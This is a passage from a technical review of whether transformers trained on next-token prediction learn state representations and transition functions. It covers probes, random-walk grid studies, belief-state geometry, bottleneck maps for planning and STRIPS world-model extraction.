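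An untrained network would have been a harder baseline to beat than random vectors. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, ran this comparison on a chess network of the same depth and width as the Connect Four ones, trained on 16 million human games. Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.1% accuracy in the trained network and 75.0% in one with random weights. Probes for whether a player was weak or strong (rated below 1550 or above 2050) scored 88.6% and 70.2%, respectively. Both differences are good evidence of learning, but without the untrained network for comparison, a score of 75% might have looked impressive next to random vectors.

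Karvonen also noticed that the skill probes on untrained networks got more accurate in deeper layers, but could not explain why. The fall in probe error after layer 1 is the Connect Four paper's best evidence that its networks compute something related to move values. If untrained networks can show the same trend, some of that fall may not be due to training.

The most relevant baseline for the paper's claim would have been probes trained on the raw board. A small network computed the Q-values from the board, so a few layers are certainly enough for that computation. The transformer might therefore represent only where the discs are, and a probe with a hidden layer might compute the Q-values from their positions. This would explain why the non-linear probes did clearly better, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the networks encode the parameters non-linearly. Full columns add to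 the problem, because their recorded value is always 0 and a probe can reduce its error just by detecting them. Other probing work has started to require baselines of this kind. *Excess Separability* (2026), which describes a probing method for detecting benchmark questions that leaked into a model's training data, includes among its required controls the strongest classifier that surface differences alone can support.

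Even with all of these controls, showing that the network uses the values would require an intervention, and a successful probe doesn't guarantee a successful edit. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers of similar size to predict an observer's views of a simple world with two drifting discs. Probes decoded the discs' positions and velocities well, but when the researchers changed the activations along the probes' directions to move a disc, the predicted view did not change as it should have. They could still control the network with a different method, which learned to produce a complete activation vector from the desired state. The corresponding experiment for Connect Four would have been to edit the activations until the probe's output indicated column 2 as the best move, then check whether the network predicted column 2.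 This would have tested whether the networks use a representation of the policy.

### A direct test of the falling rule

The coordinate format allows a test of the transition function that needs no probe. A network trained on coordinates assigns a probability to each of the 42 cells, and each cell consists of a column c and a row r. After a history h, these probabilities split into a policy and a transition:

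p(c, r | h) = π(c | h) · P(r | c, h).

Suppose column 4 already contains two discs, so the next one must land in row 3. If the network assigns probability 0.30 to row 3 of that column and 0.01 to its other five cells combined, its predicted probability that the player chooses column 4 is 0.31. Given that choice, the probability it assigns to the correct row is 0.30/0.31, or about 97%. The same calculation works for each of the other columns, including ones the player would almost never choose.

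The test would be most informative on those unpopular columns, because a network could model them poorly with little effect on its training loss. Test boards would be easy to find, since Connect Four games soon diverge and most mid-game positions will not have occurred in training. Chen and colleagues had the trained networks and transcripts they needed, but report no such result.

The coordinate networks would probably do well at predicting the row, at least in commonly played columns, because training penalises them for putting probability on the wrong one. The paper's title may therefore be true of these networks, even though its probes don't test it. Success would rule out that a network has learned only which columns are popular, but it would not show that the network updates a board move by move, because counting the earlier discs in each column is enough to find the right row. The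 networks trained on columns never output a row, so the closest test for them is whether they stop predicting a column once it contains six discs.

A gridworld would have made it even easier to separate values from transitions. An agent heading for cell 3 and one heading for cell 7 assign different values to the same moves, but the transition function is the same for both. The project seems to have included a gridworld, since YuxiChen25's *Transformers Learn MDP Transitions*, the GitHub description of the paper's code, lists steps for generating gridworld data, training transformers on it and probing them, alongside the steps for Connect Four. The published paper has results only for Connect Four.

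### Hidden subgoals in a gridworld

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), a Google team, later ran a very similar experiment for a different purpose. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, they wanted to find high-level actions inside sequence models that reinforcement learning could use. Their grid has 7 × 7 cells, with four walls and eight coloured cells in random places. Expert agents take the shortest path from colour to colour in a set order. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and visiting both colours of a pair is one subgoal. Each training task is a sequence of three subgoals.

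A six-layer transformer learned to predict an agent's next action from the layout and the agent's position at every step. Its input did not include the agent's current subgoal, but a linear probe on the activations identified it about 50% of the time from the middle layers on, compared with about 30% in the early layers and 25% by chance. No probe could get close to 100%, because an agent's first few steps are often consistent with several subgoals. The probe's probability for the correct subgoal increased as the agent's moves provided more evidence.

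Fifty per cent is modest, and Karvonen's untrained networks give reason to doubt the comparison between layers. The interventions are more convincing. For each subgoal, the researchers froze the network and trained a small matrix that modifies the activations at one layer. They then switched on these matrices in turn to steer the network through a new task with six subgoals, twice as many as in training. None of the new task's pairs of consecutive subgoals had occurred in the training tasks. The steered network completed the route with a high success rate, and did best with the matrices inserted near the middle layer.

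The matrices learn from demonstrations labelled with the subgoal, so some of the skill could lie in them rather than in the transformer. A further experiment makes it less likely that the matrices account for all of the skill. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, without any labels, to generate such matrices and decide when to switch between them. When the transformer had already learned to predict actions and was frozen, the switches lined up with the changes of subgoal. When they trained both networks together from the start, the second one usually switched once at the beginning and never again. The subgoal structure therefore seems to come from ordinary next-token training.

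Karvonen's chess network provides similar evidence about another policy variable, the skill of the players. Subtracting the network's average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong players gives a skill vector. Adding this kind of vector to the network's activations raised its win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 49.6% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.5%. In games that started from boards scrambled by 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 15.7% to 31.3%. The rules of chess are the same at every skill level, so the intervention changed the policy.

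*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence from language models. It found that, on coding problems with several sub-tasks, a small set of attention heads encodes which sub-task comes next. Copying that encoding into a program in another language made the model carry out the same operation there, using different tokens.

These results give stronger evidence than the Connect Four probes do that next-token training produces representations of policy variables, because changing the representation changes the behaviour. They don't test whether the model learns the transition function, because Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer receives the agent's new position as input after every move and can pursue a subgoal without representing where an untaken action would have led. Learning about dynamics may still help a network to represent goals. Some of their networks were also trained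 to predict the next observation, and giving this task some weight made the subgoals easier to control. With very little weight on it, some networks never formed a usable representation of the subgoals, though the researchers suspect this is a quirk of their grid.

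## How position emerges in a model trained on random walks

Training on uniformly random moves doesn't reward a network for tracking position. In *Grid-World Representations in Transformers Reflect Predictive Geometry*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) added the constraint that a walker starting at the origin of an infinite square lattice must be at a fixed endpoint after exactly T moves, with all such paths equally likely. The transformers receive only the moves, written L, R, U and D, and learn to predict the next one. The best prediction depends on the walker's position and the number of moves left. The process is simple enough that the researchers could calculate this prediction exactly and look in the activations for the quantities that determine it.

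### The next-move formula

The formula is easiest to derive in the diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, because every move changes both by 1.

| Move | Change in u | Change in v |
|---|---|---|
| R | +1 | +1 |
| L | −1 | −1 |
| U | +1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | +1 |

Each combination of signs appears once, so choosing a move amounts to choosing a sign for u and, independently, a sign for v.

Suppose T is 20, the endpoint is the origin, and the walker is at (2, 0) after 8 moves. Then u and v are both 2, and 12 moves remain. For u to return to 0, five of its remaining changes must be +1 and seven must be −1. All orders are equally likely, so the next change is −1 with probability 7/12. The same is true of v. The next move is therefore L with probability 7/12 × 7/12 = 49/144, U or D with probability 35/144 each, and R with probability 25/144.

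In general, with τ moves left and an endpoint whose diagonal coordinates are p_u and p_v,

P(move) = ¼ · (1 + Δu · (p_u − u)/τ) · (1 + Δv · (p_v − v)/τ),

where Δu and Δv are the move's entries in the table. Time matters as much as position. At (2, 0) with two moves left, L is certain, but with 992 moves left its probability is only 0.251.

In MDP terms, this formula is the walker's policy, and the state is the position and the number of moves made. The transition function adds one of four fixed displacements to the position and 1 to the move count.

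Position and move count together form a sufficient statistic, meaning that they predict the future as well as the whole history does. The 21,844 possible histories of one to seven moves reduce to 203 combinations of position and move count. The next-move distribution alone is not sufficient. At the origin, each of the four moves has probability 1/4 whether the walker has made two moves or six, but if it then goes right, the probability that it returns on the next move is 0.280 in the first case and 0.290 in the second.

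Tracking these quantities improves the predictions only slightly. With T = 20 and the endpoint at the origin, a perfect predictor's loss over moves 2 to 8 is about 0.014 lower than the loss from always assigning each move a probability of 1/4. A network in the paper's first version achieved more than 99.9% of that gain. With T = 1000, the whole gain is about 0.000004. The corresponding network's loss exceeded the perfect predictor's by more than that, so it did worse than a constant 1/4 would have. This may be why activations matched the theory less closely at longer horizons.

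### Averaging the moves

A later version of the paper covers 36 transformers with one or two layers, trained on three kinds of walk: walks with a single endpoint, walks to either of two endpoints, and walks that have to avoid obstacles. All 36 came within 0.014% of the best possible loss.

Brenner and colleagues found that after the first attention layer, these networks' activations encode x/t, y/t and log t, where (x, y) is the walker's position and t is the number of moves so far. These three numbers determine the position and the time, so they are enough to predict the probabilities of all the walker's future moves. The feedforward network then turns them into the probabilities for the next move.

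To test this, the researchers fitted linear maps in both directions. Besides using an ordinary probe to predict the three numbers from the activations, they predicted the activations from the three numbers, which shows how much else the activations contain. After attention, the three numbers accounted for 84% to 99% of the variance in the activations. This excludes any trace of the route, because the researchers first averaged over different routes to the same position at the same time. After the feedforward network, the share fell to between 71% and 86% for the single-endpoint walker, and the next-move distribution could be decoded almost perfectly.

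According to the paper's first version, the final activations are expected to match the next-move distribution, because the output is a linear function of them and training fits the output to that distribution. The training loss does not require a separate, earlier stage that represents position.

In a single-endpoint network, attention computes the position from vectors contributed by the past moves. Each vector is almost exactly the sum of a code for the move and a code for its place in the sequence. Attention gives all past moves nearly equal weight, so its output is an average of these vectors. Opposite moves cancel, which leaves the average displacement (x/t, y/t). The averaged place codes depend only on t and so indicate the time.

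For the walker at (2, 0) after 8 moves, the average displacement is (0.25, 0). The formula uses displacement divided by time left, so the later computation has to multiply this average by 8/12, which gives 1/6 for the first coordinate. The probability that the next change in u is −1 is ½ × (1 + 1/6) = 7/12, as before.

The network thus adds up all the past moves at once, which is possible on an open grid, instead of applying a transition step by step. A one-layer transformer cannot apply transitions step by step because its attention reads the embeddings of past moves, not the positions computed from them. Editing the position encoded after the fifth move could change the prediction of the sixth move, but it would not change the position encoded after the sixth move.

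### Walkers with obstacles and networks with recurrence

Networks trained on the three kinds of walker must make different predictions, but all can use the walker's position to do so. Brenner and colleagues compared their networks using linear centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. After attention, similarity across variants was 0.95 to 0.97, except for one weaker variant that scored as low as 0.72. After the feedforward stage, networks trained on different walkers were less alike.

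Obstacles provide a sharper test because they can give different positions the same next-move distribution. If obstacles block every direction but left in two distant cells, L has probability 1 in both, and a network that represented only the next-move distribution would have the same activations for both cells. In the obstacle networks, the three numbers still accounted for 84% to 97% of the variance after attention, and for 8% to 75% after the feedforward stage. The activations after attention therefore represent more than the next-move distribution.

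The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read one move at a time and update a single vector. On the walkers without obstacles, these predicted as well as the transformers, with a loss at most 0.002% above the ideal. With obstacles, the smallest ones did slightly worse. Probes could read both the position features and the next-move distribution from their vectors, but the recurrent networks had no separate position stage. Even in those with two recurrent layers, both layers arranged the inputs in nearly the same way. Accurate predictions on these walks therefore don't show how a network made them, and the two-stage order seems to come from the transformer's architecture rather than the task.

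### Shortcuts to automata

The averaging method is a simple case of a more general theory. Liu and colleagues studied semiautomata, systems with a finite number of states and the rule

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where q is the state and σ the input. If the inputs are actions, δ is the transition function of a deterministic MDP. A recurrent network can follow the rule directly by applying δ once per input, but a transformer has too few layers for that. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence, and they proved that every semiautomaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the length.

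The proof treats each action as a function on all the states. In the nine-cell grid with the wall between 5 and 6, E sends cells 1 through 9 to 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9, and S sends them to 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 7, 8, 9. Looking up E's results in S's list gives a single list for "E then S": 5, 6, 6, 8, 8, 9, 8, 9, 9. A network can combine neighbouring actions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Combining eight moves this way takes three rounds, and combining a thousand takes ten.

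A network that worked this way would not compute the states in order, but it would contain the grid's entire transition function, because the lists for N, E, S and W hold all 36 rows. The fact that a network doesn't simulate a walk step by step is therefore not evidence that it lacks the transition function.

Tracking the walkers requires an even simpler mechanism because a move has the same effect everywhere, so adding up the moves is enough. This sum would give wrong positions if the walkers could bump into barriers. In the nine-cell grid, E S E from cell 1 leads to cell 5, but adding up the moves gives two columns east and one row south, which is cell 6. For a line with a barrier at each end, Liu and colleagues' two-layer construction adds up the moves and also detects the nearest barrier contacts. In networks trained on this task, they found a first-layer head with uniform attention and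 later heads that picked out contacts with the left or right barrier.

Their main experiments gave the networks the true state as a label at every step, much more help than the walker networks got. On sequences of 100 inputs, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every finite semiautomaton they tried. On a line of nine cells, networks reached 100% even when the only label was whether the agent was at a boundary.

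The shortcuts were brittle, however. A transformer can determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s by counting them and then converting the count to "odd" or "even". The trained networks made more mistakes on counts that were rare in training, as would be expected if they used this method. They also failed on longer sequences, while recurrent networks remained perfectly accurate. Liu and colleagues got a transformer to learn the step-by-step solution by having it write out intermediate states and favour recent tokens, and it then handled longer sequences too.

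The walker networks may well have the same weakness, since their feedforward stage has to learn to rescale the average for each value of t. Brenner and colleagues didn't test this. Their training runs drew about 179 million sequences of eight moves, but only 65,536 such sequences exist, so almost no unseen sequences were left for testing generalisation.

### Belief-state geometry

The walker study builds on experiments in which the state is hidden from the predictor. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best keep a belief state, a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states. After token x, Bayes' rule updates it to

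η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**).

Here T^(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One such model, Mess3, has three hidden states. In one setting, each state persists with probability 0.7 and emits its own letter (A, B or C) with probability 0.6. An observer who starts with no information and reads an A should assign the three states probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. If a B follows, these become 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

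Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on tokens from a Mess3 process and used linear regression to recover the fractal of belief states from its activations (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). When they shuffled the beliefs across sequences, the regression mapped all the activations to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, though, different beliefs lead to different next-token predictions, so the fractal could just reflect those predictions. The team's second process avoids this ambiguity because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The full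 geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

Shai and colleagues explain why training a network to predict the next token would produce this. Two histories may require the same prediction now but different predictions later, as when a walker is at the origin after two moves or after six. A network that has discarded the difference between them can't recover it.

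Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 update a belief without applying Bayes' rule token by token. They found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each past token, ignoring how the tokens interact. For A then B in the setting above, the sum is 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13, fairly close to the exact belief. The feedforward network then corrects this approximate geometry.

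The walker networks divide the computation in the same way, but their attention weights differ. In Mess3, old tokens become less relevant, and the attention weight falls by a factor of 0.55 with each step back. The walker networks weight all moves equally, because a walker's first move displaces it as much as its latest. In both cases, the attention pattern reflects how the hidden or unwritten state changes over time. Adding separate corrections probably isn't enough for the process with three bits, because no two of its tokens are correlated and the information lies in their combinations.

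For the single-endpoint walker, the belief state is trivial because the moves determine the position. When there are two possible endpoints, the moves don't fully determine which one the walker is heading for. For example, if the endpoints are (4, 0) and (−4, 0) and T is 20, a walker at (2, 0) after 8 moves is heading for (4, 0) with probability 0.93. This probability still depends only on position and time, so the same first stage is enough.

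Later work has found belief-state geometry in less artificial settings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports it in transformers trained on ordinary-looking prose that a language model wrote while the experimenters steered it with a hidden Markov chain. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes could read belief states from the off-the-shelf model Qwen3.5-9B when its prompt contained only a hidden Markov model's tokens.

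### Whether the networks use what the probes find

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted ordinary least-squares probes to the activations of Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network. The probes recovered the beliefs with very little error, but changing the activations along the probes' directions had almost no effect on the output. About 92% of the probes' weight lay on a single direction in which the activations hardly vary. Probes fitted with a penalty on large weights recovered the beliefs less accurately, but steering with them cut the error in the resulting predictions by a factor of about 100.

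Brenner and colleagues also used least-squares fits and made no interventions. Their reverse fits should be less vulnerable to this problem, because a direction with almost no variance adds almost nothing to the score. It would also be hard for their one-layer network to bypass the position code, because information about earlier moves can reach the prediction only through the output of attention.

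A related case has been tested with interventions. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two interacting agents and found the beliefs about each agent in a separate part of the activations. When they replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence, the output moved about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the new combination. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

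### Displacements and transitions

The walker study is good evidence of state tracking, because networks trained only on moves came to encode position and time. The last few moves alone can't explain this, since the average covers the whole history. But on an open lattice, position is just a summary of how often each action has occurred, so this environment can't distinguish a network that represents places from one that counts actions.

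The same simplicity makes it hard to say whether the networks learned the transition function. On the lattice, that function consists of four displacements, and the codes that attention averages contain them, up to a change of scale. In that sense the networks encode what each action does. But they didn't have to predict the result of an action, or apply a displacement to an encoded position to get the next one. Once attention had computed the position, a table with 203 rows, one for each combination of position and move count, could supply all the next-move distributions.

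Obstacles make the transition function less uniform, but these walkers never bump into them, so the records contain no examples of what a bump does. If an experimenter wrote a bump into the history, the averaging mechanism would presumably place the walker inside the obstacle. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a benchmark for claims about states inside transformers, requires more than decodable beliefs. States extracted from the activations must also predict held-out transitions, and intervening on a state must have the effects expected of that state.

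## Extracting a transition model that a planner can use

A planner needs to know the state each action leads to, in a form to which it can apply the next action. Decoding the current position from a network's activations doesn't provide that. Two research groups have extracted full transition models from trained transformers and given them to ordinary planning software, which found routes and plans that worked. Both groups went beyond plain next-token training, so it matters how much of each extracted model came from the network.

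### A room with four colours

*Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) uses simulated rooms of 15 by 20 cells. Each cell has one of four colours, and the agent observes only the colour. Such observations are aliased, meaning that different states produce the same one. One 4 × 4 patch of colours also appears twice in each room, which makes cells even harder to tell apart. The agent walks at random and stays in place when it hits a wall. The training data consists of 2,048 walks, each with 400 colours and the actions between them.

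An ordinary four-layer transformer, trained only to predict the next colour, got 99.0% of colours right on new walks. It must have used the history, because the current colour gives very little information about where the agent is.

The researchers then tested planning. The model reads the first 50 observations of a new walk, and the task is to find a short route from the current cell to the one that the walk reaches at observation 350. The walk takes 300 moves to get there, but the shortest routes average about 11.

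The ordinary transformer provides no map to search, so Dedieu and colleagues used it to simulate 100 random sequences of 300 moves, feeding each predicted colour back in as input. Many cells share the target's colour, so when a predicted colour matched it, they checked whether the agent had arrived by continuing the simulation with the last 50 moves of the real walk. They kept the route only if every predicted colour matched. This check raised the share of valid proposed routes from under 1% to 39%. Even so, the method improved on the 300-move route in only 30% of problems, and its routes were on average 17 times as long as necessary.

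A systematic search wouldn't help much, because there are about 4.2 million sequences of 11 moves, whereas a planner with a map has at most 300 cells to visit. The search has no way to recognise that two simulated histories have ended in the same cell. The ordinary transformer's activations may well contain this information, so its poor results reflect the search method as much as the network.

### A bottleneck with 1,000 codes

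Dedieu and colleagues made the cells recognisable by adding a discrete bottleneck after the transformer's last layer. The transformer produces an activation e after each colour, before it reads the next action. The bottleneck replaces e with the nearest of K = 1,000 learned vectors, or codes:

φ(e) = argmin_k ‖e − d_k‖².

A small network then receives only the code d_φ(e) and the next action, and predicts the next colour. The code must therefore carry everything from the history that this prediction needs. An extra term in the loss pulls the codes and the activations towards each other.

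After training, Dedieu and colleagues run the network on the recorded walks and write down the code at every step. If the walk goes from code 17 to code 204 after action 1, they add one to the count C(17, 1, 204). They then draw an edge from code i to code k, labelled with the action that most often led from i to k, if that action's count is at least a tenth of the largest count in the table. This threshold mostly removes rare codes from the start of walks, when the network can't yet tell where the agent is. Next, they merge duplicate nodes and assign each discarded code to the remaining node with the most similar transitions. A standard shortest-path program plans routes on the resulting graph.

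The table shows averages over ten rooms. The map error is the amount of editing needed to turn the learned graph into the true one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Model | Next colour correct | Improves on the 300-move route | Length relative to shortest | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 | – |
| Recurrent network | 98.9% | 32.0% | 16.8 | – |
| Bottleneck, predicts one step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 | 0.53 |
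| Bottleneck, predicts one step and next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Bottleneck, predicts three steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Four bottlenecks, predict three steps | 99.0% | 96.6% | 1.0 | 0.19 |

The models predict the next colour about equally well, but their success rates at planning range from 7% to nearly 100%. The one-step model has a perfect length ratio only because the ratio excludes failures. A one-step version with four bottlenecks did about as badly at planning, and the problems it solved needed 2.2 moves on average.

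The good maps also allow new kinds of query. To get routes that avoid a certain colour where possible, the researchers only had to penalise the edges leading to that colour. The three-step model still succeeded in 99.6% of problems, with routes that averaged 13.1 moves instead of 10.7.

### Merged cells and false shortcuts

In the one-step model, two cells can share a code if each action leads to the same colour from both. With four actions and four colours, there are only 4^4 = 256 combinations of next colours, so in a room of 300 cells, some cells must have the same combination. Merging two such cells into one node doesn't make next-colour predictions less accurate, but the cells may be far apart, and the planner treats the merged node as a shortcut between them.

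The code doesn't have to preserve a distinction that the network will need later, because the transformer can reread the whole history at the next step. This need not conflict with the argument by Shai and colleagues that a network has to keep any such distinction.

Predicting three steps ahead changes what the code has to contain, because the small network now receives one code and up to three actions, with no colours in between. Each of the four inner cells of the repeated patch has the same neighbours as its counterpart in the other copy, so one step can't distinguish them. But two moves in the right direction lead out of the patch, where the surroundings usually differ.

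The other remedy is to predict the next code as well as the next colour. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the target code, and a second small network learns to predict it from the current code and action. Two cells can then share a code without penalty only if each action takes them to cells that also share a code. Matching cells at the edges of the two copies of the patch have different neighbours, so they get different codes. The cells next to them must then get different codes too, and so on towards the centre of the patch.

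A map's overall similarity to the true one is a poor guide to whether a planner can use it. In rooms with 12 colours, the one-step model with four bottlenecks has an average map error of 0.03, the lowest of any model, yet it solves only 59% of the problems. The three-step model has a map error of 0.16 and solves 99.8%. The one-step model merges few cells, because chance overlaps are rare when four colours can be combined in 12^4 = 20,736 ways. In the example that Dedieu and colleagues illustrate, it merges just four pairs, all inside the repeated patch. But merged cells create false shortcuts, which a shortest-path program tends to use, so a few of them do more harm than many missing or superfluous edges.

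Noise in the training data has a similar effect. With 30% of the training colours replaced at random, the three-step model still predicted 93.9% of colours correctly on clean test walks, but its planning success fell to 58%.

The method also worked in simulated 3D rooms, where the agent could move forward or turn left or right. The researchers sorted its camera images into 128 classes and used the classes as observations. A three-step model with four bottlenecks solved 99.95% of the problems, but training failed with a single bottleneck. The successful model's map had four nodes for each location, one for each direction the agent could face.

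### What the counting contributes

The network supplies the nodes of these maps, but the edges come from counting real moves. When the researchers record a move from code 17 to code 204, the network has already received the colour of the new cell, so it only has to recognise the cell, not predict it. A network that cannot predict which cell an action leads to could therefore produce the same graph if it located the agent by matching recent colours and actions to stored sequences.

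The graph also does not need to generalise. A room has 1,200 cell-action pairs, and the training walks contain about 817,000 moves, so each pair occurs almost 700 times on average. If the researchers had withheld a pair, its count would have been zero and the graph would have had no edge there.

Still, recognising the place is most of the difficulty in this environment. Counting transitions between colours instead of codes would give a four-node map, which is useless for finding a route. The maps are therefore strong evidence of state tracking, although during one stretch of ten perfect predictions, the agent's position on the map jumped five times between nodes that weren't neighbours. Dedieu and colleagues attribute such jumps to errors in their clean-up steps.

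The networks after the bottleneck must also encode some information about transitions, because the three-step network predicts the colour after three actions without being given the colours in between. The network that predicts the next code is even closer to an internal transition operation. Its training target is essentially the condition g(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, with codes as the vectors for states. But the planner used the counts in every case, so its success doesn't show how accurate this operation is.

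Dedieu and colleagues also trained a model on up to 10,000 smaller rooms and used it to map rooms that weren't in the training data, each from four walks. With enough training rooms, planning was nearly perfect. But all the rooms had the same layout and differed only in which four of 30 colours filled it. The model predicted each colour's rank among those seen so far, which reduces the rooms to 24 possible orderings. The result shows that the network can recognise a familiar layout in new colours, but not that it can learn a new transition function.

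### Preconditions and effects

A network that reads only actions gets no new observation to correct its idea of the state. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, studied this case with environments written in STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that dates from around 1970. A STRIPS state is a set of facts, called atoms, that are currently true. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of atoms it adds and a list of atoms it deletes. For example, a robot hand might have two actions:

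| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up | hand empty | holding | hand empty |
| put down | holding | hand empty | holding |

If all of an action's preconditions are true in state s, the next state is

f(a, s) = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

The lists therefore define the transition function of a deterministic MDP. The network is trained on action sequences, without the lists or any atoms. It learns to predict whether each action was possible at that point, using both possible sequences such as "pick up, put down, pick up" and impossible ones such as "pick up, pick up".

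With only these two actions, action statistics would be enough, because an action is possible if it differs from the one before. But if the robot can also move its arm, any number of arm movements can come between two hand actions, so no fixed window of recent actions will always include the last hand action.

An action is impossible if the most recent earlier action to affect one of its preconditions deleted that precondition. If no earlier action affected a precondition, Núñez-Molina and colleagues count it as satisfied, since the sequence doesn't contradict it.

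Their first network, the STRIPS Transformer, has this rule built in. It has a single layer with one attention head per atom, and each head stores three numbers between 0 and 1 for every action:

- the query, which is 1 if the atom is a precondition of the action
- the key, which is 1 if the action adds or deletes the atom
- the value, which is 1 if the action deletes it

In the sequence "pick up, pick up", the head for "hand empty" gives the second action a query of 1 and the first a key of 1, so it attends from the second to the first. The first action's value is also 1, so the head outputs 1. The network classifies an action as impossible if any head outputs 1, so it classifies the second "pick up" as impossible.

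After training, the researchers round the stored numbers to 0 or 1 and read off the lists. They prove that every STRIPS model can be represented exactly in this way. They also prove that if the rounded network classifies every possible sequence correctly, the extracted model allows exactly the same sequences as the true one. In that case, the weights contain the transition function, although the network never computes a full state or updates a state step by step.

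The 2025 experiments used five small environments. The largest, which involved stacking three blocks, had 16 atoms and 18 actions. The researchers set the number of heads to the true number of atoms. With 50 training sequences of up to 30 actions, every run classified the training data perfectly, but average accuracy on test sequences of up to 50 actions was only 61%, evidently because many wrong sets of lists fit so little data. With 2,000 training sequences, average accuracy was 99.8%, and the best run made no mistakes on 10,000 test sequences.

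### Stick-breaking attention

The rule depends on the *latest* relevant action, and standard attention has no built-in preference for it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues therefore use stick-breaking attention, a method from earlier work on language models. If S(i, j) is the score between 0 and 1 that action i gives to an earlier action j, the attention weight is

S'(i, j) = S(i, j) · ∏ (1 − S(i, k)), for all k between j and i.

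Suppose three earlier actions have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, from oldest to newest. The newest gets a weight of 0.5. The middle one gets 0.8 of the remaining half, or 0.4, and the oldest gets the last 0.1. If all scores are 0 or 1, the most recent action that scores 1 gets all the weight. The random-walk networks of Brenner and colleagues instead needed equal weight on all past moves, because displacements add up, whereas in STRIPS a later effect overwrites an earlier one.

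In the version published in 2026, Núñez-Molina and colleagues also use stick-breaking attention in an otherwise standard transformer with several layers and no positional encodings. None of its heads corresponds to a particular atom, so its weights can't be read as lists. To extract a model, the researchers give each atom a test action that is possible only if the atom is true. They append these actions to a sequence to find out which atoms the network treats as true at that point, and they settle disagreements between sequences by majority vote. Other extra actions at the start of each sequence identify the initial state.

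They trained both networks on larger versions of five standard planning problems, then gave the extracted models to an off-the-shelf planner. The table shows averages over three runs with 100 initial states. "Sequences" is the network's accuracy on test sequences longer than those in training, and "plans" is the share of problems for which the extracted model led to a valid plan.

| Environment | STRIPS Transformer: sequences | Plans | Stick-breaking transformer: sequences | Plans |
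|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 8 blocks | 99.6% | 91% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Ferrying 8 cars | 93.0% | 88% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Sliding puzzle, 8 tiles | 85.5% | 69% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Maze, 7 × 7 | 42.8% | 15% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Deliveries in 5 cities | 85.1% | 38% | 97.8% | 100% |

Having the right structure built in did not make the STRIPS Transformer easier to train. In the maze it averaged only 78% even on its training data, which suggests that training often got stuck in a poor solution. If the extracted model wrongly allows an action, the plan may contain an impossible step, as happened in 31% of the sliding puzzles. The planner may also find no plan because the model wrongly forbids an action, as happened in 11% of the ferry problems.

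The models extracted from the stick-breaking transformer often did better than the network itself. With eight blocks to stack, the extracted model planned perfectly after 1,000 training sequences, while the network needed 5,000 to get more than 90% of the test sequences right. A long sequence gives the network many chances to make a mistake, whereas the majority vote can remove occasional errors.

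Standard softmax attention widens this gap. Transformers that used it failed on sequences longer than those in training, but symbolic models extracted from them using short sequences still worked for long plans. This may be partly because softmax spreads attention over more actions as the sequence grows. If the relevant action's score exceeds all others by 5, softmax gives it about 148 times the weight of any other action. It then gets 94% of the attention among ten other actions, but only 13% among 1,000. Short sequences avoid this problem and are enough to show what each action adds and deletes. A planner can then apply those effects any number of times.

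So a network can fail on long sequences even when a correct transition function can be extracted from its behaviour on short ones. Such failure is good evidence that the network doesn't apply the function reliably, but only weak evidence that it never learned what the actions do.

### What each extraction needed

| | Bottleneck transformer | STRIPS Transformer | Stick-breaking transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
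| Training target | next three colours, or next colour and code | whether each action is possible | whether each action is possible |
| Help from the architecture | a fixed set of codes | one head per atom, with slots for the lists | attention that favours recent actions |
| Help from the data | a colour after every move | impossible actions with labels | the same, plus test actions for atoms |
| Source of the transitions | counts of real moves | rounded weights | the network's outputs after test actions |

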